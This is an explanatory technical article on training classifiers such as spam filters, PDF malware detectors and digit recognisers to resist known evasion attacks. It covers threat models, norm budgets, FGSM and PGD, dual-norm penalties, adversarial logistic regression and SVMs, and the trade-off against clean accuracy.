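# Regularising a classifier against a known attack, and what it costs in clean accuracy

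## What does it mean to regularise a classifier against a known adversary?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs by the object they show. Regularising a classifier means adding a penalty to the quantity that its training minimises, so that training favours some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Such penalties are usually meant to stop a model from memorising accidents of its training data. A penalty against a known adversary is instead meant for a defender who expects someone to tamper with the inputs and can specify, before training starts, something about that person's method, limits or aim. It makes the classifier's decisions harder for that adversary to change, but often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

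### Scores, boundaries and penalties

Most classifiers compute a score for each input. A linear classifier, the simplest kind, multiplies each feature of the input (the presence of a certain word, say) by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$. A spam filter, for example, sends an email with a positive score to the spam folder and any other email to the inbox. The inputs that score zero form the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one class to the other. A linear classifier's boundary is a straight line when there are two features and a flat surface when there are more. Neural networks compute their scores through many layers of nonlinear steps, so their boundaries can bend.

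Training sets the weights. It relies on a loss function, a number that is small when the classifier confidently gives an example its correct label and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. An algorithm adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the model to bring the average loss over the training examples as low as it can. Many different settings of $\theta$ may reach about the same loss, and a regularisation term $R$ with a weight $\lambda$ breaks the tie:

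$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

With $\lambda$ at zero only the data count. As $\lambda$ grows, training accepts a worse fit in exchange for a smaller penalty.

Suppose a spam filter has two features, the words "pharmacy" and "discount", and every spam email in the training data contains both words while no legitimate email contains either. If the filter flags any email that scores above 0.5, it can give the two words weights of 2 and 0, or of 1 and 1. Spam scores 2 either way, so both pairs fit the training data equally well. A penalty on the largest weight favours the second pair. If a spammer then deletes "pharmacy", the email would score 0 under the first pair and get through, but it still scores 1 under the second, so the filter catches it.

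### An attack on a finished classifier

Spammers edit their words to get past filters. In a good word attack, the spammer leaves the sales pitch alone and appends words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, tested this attack on two filters trained on emails that Hotmail users had labelled before May 2004. Both filters add up the weights of an email's features and block it if the total passes a threshold. The appended words have negative weights, so they lower the total. A spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. One who could send test messages and see which of them the filter blocked needed only 30. Adding random dictionary words made an email look more like spam.

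The more accurate of the two filters also had the more extreme weights. At the same rate of false alarms, it missed 31% less spam than the other. But on a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked email past the filter, its most negative feature had a weight of −0.63, compared with −0.13 for the other filter. Lowd and Meek take such weights as a sign that a filter is more vulnerable to good word attacks, because very negative features disguise spam more efficiently. Ordinary training did not account for this vulnerability when setting the weights.

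*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, calls this sort of attack, which changes the inputs to a finished classifier, an evasion attack. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, needs other defences and is outside the scope of this report.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

A defender who wants to train or test against evasion needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They ask for one even from researchers with no interest in security, because without it a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For example, an attacker who can make any change can replace the input with a different one.

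They advise assuming that the attacker has the complete model and understands the defence, which is called the white-box setting. The "known" in "known adversary" refers instead to what the defender knows about the attacker. A defender who knows the attacker's limits usually also faces an attacker who knows everything about the model.

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as a function that maps each input $x$ to the set of inputs the attacker can turn it into, which always includes $x$ itself. The most common way to specify the attacker's capabilities is to choose a distance measure and allow every change up to a perturbation budget $\epsilon$.

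The measure is usually a norm, which reduces a list of changes to one number. Suppose an attacker alters three features by 0.3, −0.4 and 0. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, giving 0.7. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, here 0.5. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the size of the largest change, 0.4.

The choice of norm depends on what the attacker wants to minimise. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) uses $\ell_1$ for spam, where each feature records whether a word is present, so a budget of ten lets the sender add or remove ten words. It uses $\ell_2$ for an attacker who prefers slight changes to many pixels over obvious changes to a few. The resulting image looks slightly blurred, whereas an $\ell_1$ attack leaves scattered specks. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every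 pixel by up to $\epsilon$.

*Robust Alignment* (2026) follows common practice in training image classifiers with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the first budget lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. The second lets the attacker change a single value by up to 128 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by about 2.3 levels each. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids, so a defence built for one is not guaranteed to work against the other.

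Norms do not capture every limit on an attacker. When Demontis and colleagues simulated attacks on a detector of malicious PDF files, they let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removal can break the file. An attacker may also not care how small the changes are. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone who writes a malicious program cares whether it still does its damage, and they call norm-bounded threat models highly limited. They defend such models on the grounds that a classifier that fails under these simplified conditions will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

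Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and budget. A filter that sorts 95 emails out of 100 correctly, and 60 once the attacker has edited them, has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 60%. Robust accuracy means little without its budget, so *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) reports it at seven budgets, from 0.05 to 0.35. Testers usually can't compute the true worst case over all allowed changes, so they run an attack and count the failures, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

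### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each feature whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and then moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

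This single step raised the error rate of a simple handwritten-digit classifier to 99.9% with $\epsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values between 0 and 1.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the allowed region around $x$, a projection $\Pi$ brings the input back to the nearest point inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step for an $\ell_\infty$ budget as

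$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The $\ell_\infty$ attack in *Robust Alignment* takes ten steps of 2/255 within its budget of 8/255. Four steps can reach the edge of the allowed region, which leaves six for searching along it.

### From knowledge of the attacker to a penalty

Once the defender has written an attack down, the penalty can measure the harm that this attack does. The general objective is

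$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\left[H(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

where the first term is the clean loss, $H$ measures harm under the known attack, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the data. What goes into $H$ depends on what the defender knows.

A defender who knows the exact procedure can run it during training and let $H$ be the loss on the inputs it produces, which is one form of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss after FGSM, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) keeps the equal weighting and replaces FGSM with a 20-step PGD attack.

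Knowing the set of allowed changes, $S$, supports a stronger claim. $H$ is then the highest loss that any change in the set can cause, $\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$, regardless of the attack used. If this worst-case loss is small enough for every input, no allowed change can fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues drop the clean term and minimise only the worst-case loss, and they contrast this approach with defending only against specific known attacks. For linear classifiers, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, and under suitable conditions the penalty becomes a norm of the weights, like the penalty on the largest weight in the pharmacy example.

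For neural networks, the maximum loss over the set of allowed perturbations is generally too hard to compute, so trainers use PGD to approximate it. In practice, a defender who specifies a set is therefore training against PGD, and can claim robustness to the whole set only to the extent that PGD comes close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This is good evidence for the networks they tried, but, as they acknowledge, it cannot rule out an isolated, much more harmful input that the gradients do not lead to.

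A defender who knows the attacker's aim can tell which mistakes to guard against. Spammers, for example, want their spam delivered and gain nothing when a filter blocks a stranger's invoice. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter only malicious items. Each change has a cost, and the adversary leaves an item alone when disguising it would cost more than it earns. A penalty can use such knowledge by applying $H$ only to the malicious examples or by weighting each kind of error by its cost. A cost matrix usually records these costs, with one entry for every pair of predicted and true class. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019), the classifier picks the class with the lowest expected cost, which need not be the most probable class.

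The choice of $\lambda$ depends partly on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, the expected loss is $(1-q)$ times the clean loss plus $q$ times the loss under attack. Dividing by $1-q$ gives the loss under attack a weight of $\lambda = q/(1-q)$. Equal weights are therefore appropriate when half of all inputs are attacked, while one attack in a hundred gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.01. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses a separate parameter for frequency, the probability $p$ that an input comes from an attacker. Other work chooses $\lambda$ by precedent. *Robust Alignment* uses 6 for an established penalty called TRADES and 1 for its own, but these values are not directly comparable because the two methods penalise different things.

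All of this knowledge may be approximate. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs, but concede that this is unlikely in practice. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), a separate work on the same problem, the attacker's true cost is 0.5 per changed word, and the defender assumes only that it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

### How the penalty biases decisions

The penalty biases decisions by moving the decision boundary away from where clean data alone would put it. Suppose that a filter rates emails on a single scale of suspicion, that legitimate emails average 10 and spam averages 14, and that the two groups are equally large and follow the same bell-shaped spread. A threshold of 12 makes the fewest errors. If the spammer can lower the rating of any spam email by 1, edited spam averages 13, and the best threshold against it is 11.5. An objective that counts errors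 on clean and attacked emails together puts the threshold between 11.5 and 12, closer to 11.5 as $\lambda$ grows. Some legitimate emails that used to reach the inbox then land in the spam folder, even when nobody attacks.

If the attacker could also raise the rating of legitimate emails by 1, the two effects would cancel and the threshold would stay at 12. Attacks on images often have this symmetry, since the attacker can alter images of any class. In those cases, training mostly changes the boundary's direction or shape, by moving weight away from features that the attacker can change substantially with a small budget. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this for linear classifiers by drawing the set of allowed changes around the training points nearest the boundary. The shape of that set determines the boundary's angle.

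The pharmacy filter shows how a change of direction can reduce clean accuracy. Weights of 2 and 0 make the decision depend on "pharmacy" alone, while weights of 1 and 1 spread it over both words. If no legitimate email contains either word, the second pair loses no clean accuracy. But if a few legitimate newsletters contain "discount" without "pharmacy", weights of 2 and 0 do better on clean data because they sort every email correctly. If the newsletters are rare enough and $\lambda$ is large enough, a penalty that counts the spam getting through after one deletion still leads training to 1 and 1, and the newsletters go to the spam folder. No other choice of weights avoids the conflict, because a spam email with "pharmacy" deleted has exactly the same features as the newsletters.

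## How does a penalty change the decisions of a linear classifier?

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input's features, so an attacker's edits change the score by the weighted sum of those edits, whatever the original input. This makes the worst attack easy to compute exactly and shows which weights a given attacker can exploit.

### The worst fall in the margin

Write the two labels as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The margin of an example is $y(w \cdot x + b)$, the score counted in favour of the correct class. It is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who adds a change $\delta$ to the input turns the margin into

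$$y(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b) = y(w \cdot x + b) + y\, w \cdot \delta$$

Only the last term depends on the attacker, who tries to make it as negative as possible. The dual norm of the weights measures how much a change of size 1 can achieve:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w \cdot \delta$$

A budget of $\epsilon$ multiplies this effect by $\epsilon$. The label makes no difference to the size of the effect, because a norm treats a change and its opposite alike. The lowest margin the attacker can reach is therefore

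$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y(w \cdot (x + \delta) + b) = y(w \cdot x + b) - \epsilon \|w\|_*$$

The dual norm depends on the attacker's budget. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can move every feature by up to $\epsilon$, and reduces the margin most by moving each one against its weight. Moving feature $j$ this way reduces the margin by $\epsilon |w_j|$, so the total reduction is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is their $\ell_1$ norm.

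An $\ell_1$ attacker can change the features by a total of at most $\epsilon$. Changing feature $j$ by one unit lowers the margin by $|w_j|$, so the attacker puts the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight. The margin then falls by $\epsilon \max_j |w_j|$, which is $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the weights.

An $\ell_2$ attacker moves the input along the shortest path towards the boundary, changing each feature in proportion to its weight: $\delta = -y\,\epsilon\, w / \|w\|_2$. This lowers the margin by $\epsilon \|w\|_2$, so the $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives dual pairs of norms from Hölder's inequality, which bounds $w \cdot \delta$ by the norm of $\delta$ times the dual norm of $w$.

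In the $\ell_\infty$ case, changes that look small can do a lot of damage when there are many features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the budget per feature stays the same as the number of features grows, while the sum of the absolute weights increases. With $n$ features, an average absolute weight of $m$ and a budget of $\epsilon$ per feature, the margin falls by $\epsilon m n$. For an image of 784 pixels, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a budget of 0.25, the margin falls by 19.6.

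"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. For this model, FGSM finds the worst $\ell_\infty$ change exactly, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is always a multiple of the weights. A classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate to 99%. To a human eye, the pattern the attack added did not resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7.

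### One input under two attacks

Suppose an input has four features, $x = (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2)$, and the label $+1$, and the classifier has bias $b = 0$. Weights $A = (1, 0, 0, 0)$ use only the strong feature, while weights $B = (1, 1, 1, 1)$ use all four equally.

| Weights | Clean score | After an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.5 | After an $\ell_1$ attack of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A = (1,0,0,0)$ | 1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
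| $B = (1,1,1,1)$ | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers each feature by 0.5. Only one of these changes affects the score under $A$, so the score falls by 0.5 and the decision stays the same. All four affect the score under $B$, so it falls by 2 and the classifier gets the input wrong, even though $B$ started with the higher score.

The $\ell_1$ attacker can change the features by at most 1.2 in total. Against $A$, the attacker applies all of this to the first feature, which falls from 1 to −0.2 and makes the score negative. Against $B$, each unit of change lowers the score by 1 whichever feature it is applied to, so the score stays positive at 0.4. A defender should therefore prefer $A$ if they expect the $\ell_\infty$ attack and $B$ if they expect the $\ell_1$ attack.

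Making all the weights larger would not help, because multiplying them by ten raises the score tenfold but also lets an attack lower it by ten times as much. Robustness depends on the ratio of the margin to the dual norm of the weights, which is the smallest budget that brings the input to the boundary. For $A$ this budget is 1 in all three norms, and for $B$ it is 0.4 in $\ell_\infty$, 0.8 in $\ell_2$ and 1.6 in $\ell_1$.

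Among classifiers with $b = 0$, no weights protect this input better than $A$ against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, or better than $B$ against $\ell_1$ attacks. Each unit of weight lets an $\ell_\infty$ attacker lower the score by the same amount whichever feature it is on, so all the weight should go on the feature that adds most to the score, here the first. The effect of an $\ell_1$ attack depends only on the largest weight, so the other three can rise to the same level without strengthening the attack, and each adds 0.2 to the score. For $\ell_2$ attacks the best weights are proportional to $x$, and the smallest successful budget is about 1.06.

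An $\ell_1$ penalty sets many of a classifier's weights to zero. Demontis and colleagues, who also tested the pairing of attack and penalty on spam and malware data, note that a strong $\ell_\infty$ penalty tends to give all the weights the same small size. The pharmacy filter's even weights are an example, since deleting one word is an $\ell_1$ attack with a budget of 1, and the matching penalty is $\ell_\infty$.

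The dual norm gives the exact damage only if the attacker can make every change within the budget. In the example above, the $\ell_\infty$ attack on $B$ moves three features from 0.2 to −0.3. If the features were word frequencies, the attack could lower them only to zero, and $B$ would still have a score of 0.5 and give the right answer. For such features the formula overstates the damage, and a penalty based on it guards against changes the attacker cannot make.

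The formula also changes when attackers can push features in only one direction, such as when they can add keywords to a PDF but not remove them. If malicious files have the label $+1$, adding keywords helps the attacker only where a weight is negative, so under an $\ell_1$ budget of $\epsilon$ the score can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the size of the most negative weight. A detector with no negative weights would be immune to such additions, however large its positive weights were.

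### The penalty inside the loss

The logistic loss of an example with margin $z$ is $\log(1 + e^{-z})$. It rises whenever the margin falls, so the change that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. To train against an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, the defender can therefore put the attacked margin into the loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \epsilon \|w\|_1\right)\right)$$

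This is the adversarial logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their printed formula has the right sign only for the label $+1$. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, give a form that holds for both labels. The substitution is not specific to the logistic loss. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024) treats the same problem for any smooth, convex loss that never increases as the margin grows.

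Ordinary $\ell_1$ weight decay uses the same norm but adds it outside the loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\left(1 + \exp\left(-y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\right)\right) + \lambda \|w\|_1$$

The position matters because of how hard each version pushes the weights towards zero. Under weight decay, a small increase in $\|w\|_1$ always costs $\lambda$ per unit. In the adversarial version, example $i$ charges $\epsilon p_i$ (divided by $m$, like everything in the average), where

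$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_i}}, \qquad r_i = y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) - \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

Here $r_i$ is the margin after the attack, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model then gives to the wrong class. That probability is 0.5 at an attacked margin of 0, 0.12 at 2, and less than 0.01 at 5. An example that the classifier still classifies correctly and confidently after the worst attack therefore has almost no effect on the weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights at the same rate even when no attack within the budget could succeed, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues consider it the more pessimistic of the two.

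The term's effect does not fade if the model underfits, that is, if it cannot fit even its training data well, because many attacked margins are then close to zero or negative. At a margin of −3, for instance, $p_i$ is 0.95, so the term acts at nearly full strength. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then worsens the underfitting.

The gradient shows how. A step of training moves weight $w_j$ in proportion to the average of

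$$p_i \left(y_i x_{ij} - \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\right)$$

A weight can stay positive only if the average of $y_i x_{ij}$, with hard examples counted more heavily, exceeds $\epsilon$. In the four-feature example with $\epsilon = 0.5$, this average is 1 for the first feature, so its weight keeps growing. It is 0.2 for the other three, so training drives their weights back to zero and the weight vector ends up in the direction of $A$. But weak features can be useful in combination, and a model that already fits poorly may depend on them.

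If the two classes are equally common, setting every weight to zero minimises the loss once the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ reaches half the gap between the class averages in every feature, because the attacker can then move both averages to their midpoint. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, describe the same limit for classifiers in general, where training against a sufficiently large $\epsilon$ yields a model that always predicts the most frequent label.

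With more than two classes, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do by even more. Each class has its own weights, and adding up all their norms amounts to assuming that the attacker can do the worst possible damage to every class score at once. Usually no single change to the input does that. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the overestimate is even larger for networks with several layers. On one digit-recognition network, weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, although adversarial training with an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 gave good results.

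With two classes and plenty of data, FGSM training can still closely resemble an $\ell_1$ penalty, which statisticians call the LASSO. *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization* (Zuo, 2018) shows this for a budget that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of examples $n$ grows. Like the LASSO, FGSM training can then set the weights of irrelevant features to exactly zero. The strength of its penalty scales with the average size of the model's errors, so the penalty weakens as the errors shrink. Unlike the LASSO, it also introduces a bias if positive and negative errors are unbalanced. A real attacker's budget does not shrink as the defender collects more data, so the result is a better guide to mild adversarial training than to defence against a fixed $\epsilon$.

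### When a linear classifier can fit every example

When a training set is linearly separable, at least one linear classifier gets every example right, and usually many do. Once each of these classifiers' weights $w$ are scaled so that its smallest training margin is 1, the smallest perturbation that moves any training example to the boundary has size $1/\|w\|_*$. The classifier with the smallest dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is therefore the most robust. Faghri and colleagues take this result from the literature on robust optimisation. They stress that the defender does not have to choose $\epsilon$ in advance or give up accuracy on the training data, since all of these classifiers fit it perfectly.

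Even without a penalty, the training method affects which attacks a linear classifier resists best. On separable data, gradient descent on an unpenalised loss gradually turns the weights towards the solution that is most robust in the $\ell_2$ norm. Coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, leads to the solution that is most robust in $\ell_\infty$. A method that uses only the signs of the gradient, and so moves all the weights by equal amounts, favours robustness in $\ell_1$.

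Adding the attack to the loss changes the weight direction that gradient descent converges to. Feng and Paudice prove this for adversarial logistic regression without a constant $b$, on data that remain separable under the attack. One of their data sets has two points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both labelled $+1$, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.25. Ordinary training gives the second feature half as much weight as the first, because the point nearest the boundary has its features in that proportion. The attacker can move that point to (0.25, 0), where the second feature is zero. Adversarial training therefore converges to the direction (1, 0), which gives the second feature no weight.

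Training approaches its final direction slowly. After $t$ steps, the distance to that direction is roughly $\ln \ln t / \ln t$, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. For any attack budget and any fixed number of steps, Feng and Paudice also construct a data set on which the loss remains well above its minimum. An exact formula for the worst attack therefore does not guarantee that training will find the best weights in a reasonable time.

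### Support vector machines and a shared budget

A support vector machine, or SVM, is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - z)$ for a margin $z$. The loss is zero for margins of 1 or more, and rises by one for every unit the margin falls below 1. The usual SVM also penalises the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, normally to prevent overfitting. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty can also be read as protection against a specific attacker.

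Their attacker changes the training examples by $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$ and has a single budget $c$ for all of them together. If the training data are not linearly separable, then

$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot (x_i + \delta_i) + b)\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b)\right) + c\|w\|_*$$

for every choice of $w$ and $b$. Minimising the worst-case loss on the left is therefore the same problem as training a norm-penalised SVM on clean data. The standard SVM penalises the square of the norm, which leads to the same solutions with a different coefficient.

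The proof first shows that the attacker can raise the total hinge loss by at most the penalty, $c\|w\|_*$. A budget of $c$ can lower the margins by at most that much in total, and the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. The proof then shows that the attacker can reach this bound. Since the data are not separable, any classifier gets at least one training example wrong, and the loss on that example rises by one unit for every unit the margin falls. Using the whole budget on that example therefore raises the loss by the full $c\|w\|_*$.

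When the training data are separable, the penalty may be only an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do. Suppose every training example has a margin of at least 3 and $c\|w\|_*$ is 1.5. The attacker can lower one margin from 3 to 1.5, where the hinge loss is still zero, but the penalty still adds 1.5 to the objective. Demontis and colleagues treat non-separability as a mild condition that holds in practice. That is plausible for a large collection of emails and a short list of words, but a data set with more features than examples is almost always separable.

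The condition also fails for some SVMs that use a kernel. A kernel lets an SVM draw a flat boundary among new features computed from the inputs, and that boundary can be curved among the original features. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in the new features. Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernels, but there the attacker changes the computed features instead of the input. They offered another theorem to connect the two kinds of change, but Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) published a counterexample to it in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. The linear result does not depend on that theorem. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) add in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that Xu and colleagues gave no empirical evidence that kernel SVMs are robust.

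For a defender, the shared budget is a more serious limitation than separability. Someone who sends spam past a finished filter can edit each email up to the limit, regardless of what happens to the others. With a separate budget of $\epsilon$ for each example, the worst-case loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(0,\, 1 - y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_*\right)$$

The norm is now inside the loss, as in adversarial logistic regression, and it contributes nothing for any example whose margin is at least $1 + \epsilon\|w\|_*$.

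Suppose four training examples have margins of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, and the dual norm of the weights is 1. Their hinge losses add up to 2.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 for each example can raise the sum to 3.5, but half of the total budget has no effect because the losses on the first two examples stay at zero. An attacker who can divide the same total of 2 freely among the examples can raise the sum to 4.5 by using all of it on the example that is already misclassified.

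In a training set of 10,000 emails, a shared budget of ten words allows ten edits in the entire collection, while a separate budget of ten words for each email allows 100,000. A defender can guard against separate budgets with a penalty outside the loss by raising its coefficient from $\epsilon$ to $m\epsilon$, but this penalises the classifier for attacks on every example, including those that the attacker cannot push into the range where the hinge loss rises. Xu and colleagues regard separate budgets as too conservative for their purposes, since random noise is unlikely to produce the worst case for every example at once. An adversary who edits every message may produce it, however. The equivalence therefore does not show that an SVM with a penalty of $c\|w\|_*$ will withstand changes of size $c$ to each input.

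When a shared budget fairly describes the attack, the defender can use the theorem to design the penalty. The coefficient is the total disturbance the defender expects, or its average if the total is uncertain. The allowed changes can form any bounded set, not just one defined by a norm, as long as it contains zero and is symmetric in its effect on the score. The penalty is then the largest value of $w \cdot \delta$ over that set.

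Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs taken under varying light, where each pixel may change a great deal but all change by nearly the same amount. If they change by exactly the same amount, up to a limit $\tau$, the penalty is $\tau\left|\sum_j w_j\right|$. This is zero whenever the weights sum to zero, however large they are, because brightening the whole picture then leaves the score unchanged. An ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty would shrink those weights too, giving up some fit to the data to protect against changes that the lighting cannot cause.

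## Does it pay to match the penalty to the attack?

The matching rule for a linear classifier is to penalise the weights in the dual norm of the attack: $\ell_\infty$ against an attacker who changes a few features a lot, $\ell_1$ against one who changes every feature a little, and $\ell_2$ against one with a limit on straight-line distance. Experiments and theory both support the rule. It helps most when training examples are scarce, the attack is strong, and nothing else in the training protects the classifier.

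### Five penalties on spam, malware and digits

Demontis and colleagues trained five support vector machines that differed only in their penalty, then attacked each one. Their attacker knows the classifier completely and lowers a malicious item's score as far as the budget allows. The budget is $\ell_1$ for a sparse attacker and $\ell_2$ for a dense one.

| Penalty | Formula | Matching attack | Typical weights |
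|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ (standard SVM) | $\frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ | $\ell_2$ | small, few exact zeros |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | even |
| $\ell_1$ | $\lVert w\rVert_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | many zeros |
| Elastic net | $(1-\rho)\lVert w\rVert_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ | between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ | some zeros |
| Octagonal | $(1-\rho)\lVert w\rVert_1 + \rho\lVert w\rVert_\infty$ | between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | some zeros, the rest fairly even |

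They proposed the octagonal penalty themselves. Zero weights save memory and processing time, which matters on phones and embedded devices, and they make decisions easier to interpret. But the $\ell_\infty$ penalty, which suits sparse attacks, produces hardly any zeros. The octagonal penalty lets the defender trade one for the other, since raising $\rho$ increases security but leaves fewer weights at zero. It corresponds to an attacker who can move every feature by an amount proportional to $1-\rho$ and then make further changes to any features within an $\ell_1$ budget proportional to $\rho$.

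The spam data came from a 2007 public collection, with 200 words as features. For the PDF malware data, the features were counts of 114 keywords in each file. In the digit data, 8s stood for legitimate items and 9s for malicious ones, and the features were the 784 pixels of each image. From each data set, Demontis and colleagues drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious items, used half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

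For spam and PDF files, they simulated only sparse attacks, because these attackers want to change as few words or keywords as possible. They measured how well each classifier separated the two classes at false-alarm rates of up to 10% as the attacker changed more features. The $\ell_\infty$ machine's performance fell most slowly on both data sets, as the matching rule predicts. The octagonal machine was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights.

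The PDF results also show that a defender needs to match more than the norm. Demontis and colleagues measured the evenness of the weights as $\lVert w\rVert_1 / (d\lVert w\rVert_\infty)$, where $d$ is the number of features. This is 1 when all weights are equally large and $1/d$ when only one differs from zero. The octagonal machine had less even weights than the standard SVM but resisted the attack better. The PDF attacker can only add keywords, which helps only where a weight is negative, so the evenness of all the weights is a poor guide to resistance.

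Only the digit experiment tested a dense attack. The $\ell_\infty$ and octagonal SVMs were more secure against a sparse attack with a budget of 2,000 grey levels, enough to turn about eight pixels from black to white. Against a dense attack with a budget of 250, the standard SVM and the elastic net were more secure. These results again fit the rule, but they come from a single image of a 9. The experiments did not test the $\ell_1$ penalty against an $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is the attack it matches.

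Demontis and colleagues chose each machine's settings to maximise a sum of clean performance, evenness and the share of zero weights, with evenness counting double for spam, so a defender who tunes for clean performance alone might see different gaps between the penalties.

### A guarantee when the true rule is known

A theorem about linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class, gives the matching rule a firmer basis. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, proved it for attacks in any norm. If a prediction is wrong by $e$ on a clean input, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can raise the error to $|e| + \epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$. When the features and the noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped), the average squared error under attack is

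$$E(w) + \epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_*\sqrt{E(w)}$$

where $E(w)$ is the average squared error on clean inputs. The defender can drop the last term and minimise

$$E(w) + \epsilon^2\lVert w\rVert_*^2$$

This is an ordinary penalised problem, with the dual of the attacker's norm as the penalty and $\epsilon^2$ as its coefficient. The dropped term is never more than about 0.8 times the sum of the other two, because $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$. The solution's squared error under attack is therefore at most about 1.8 times the lowest any linear model can achieve.

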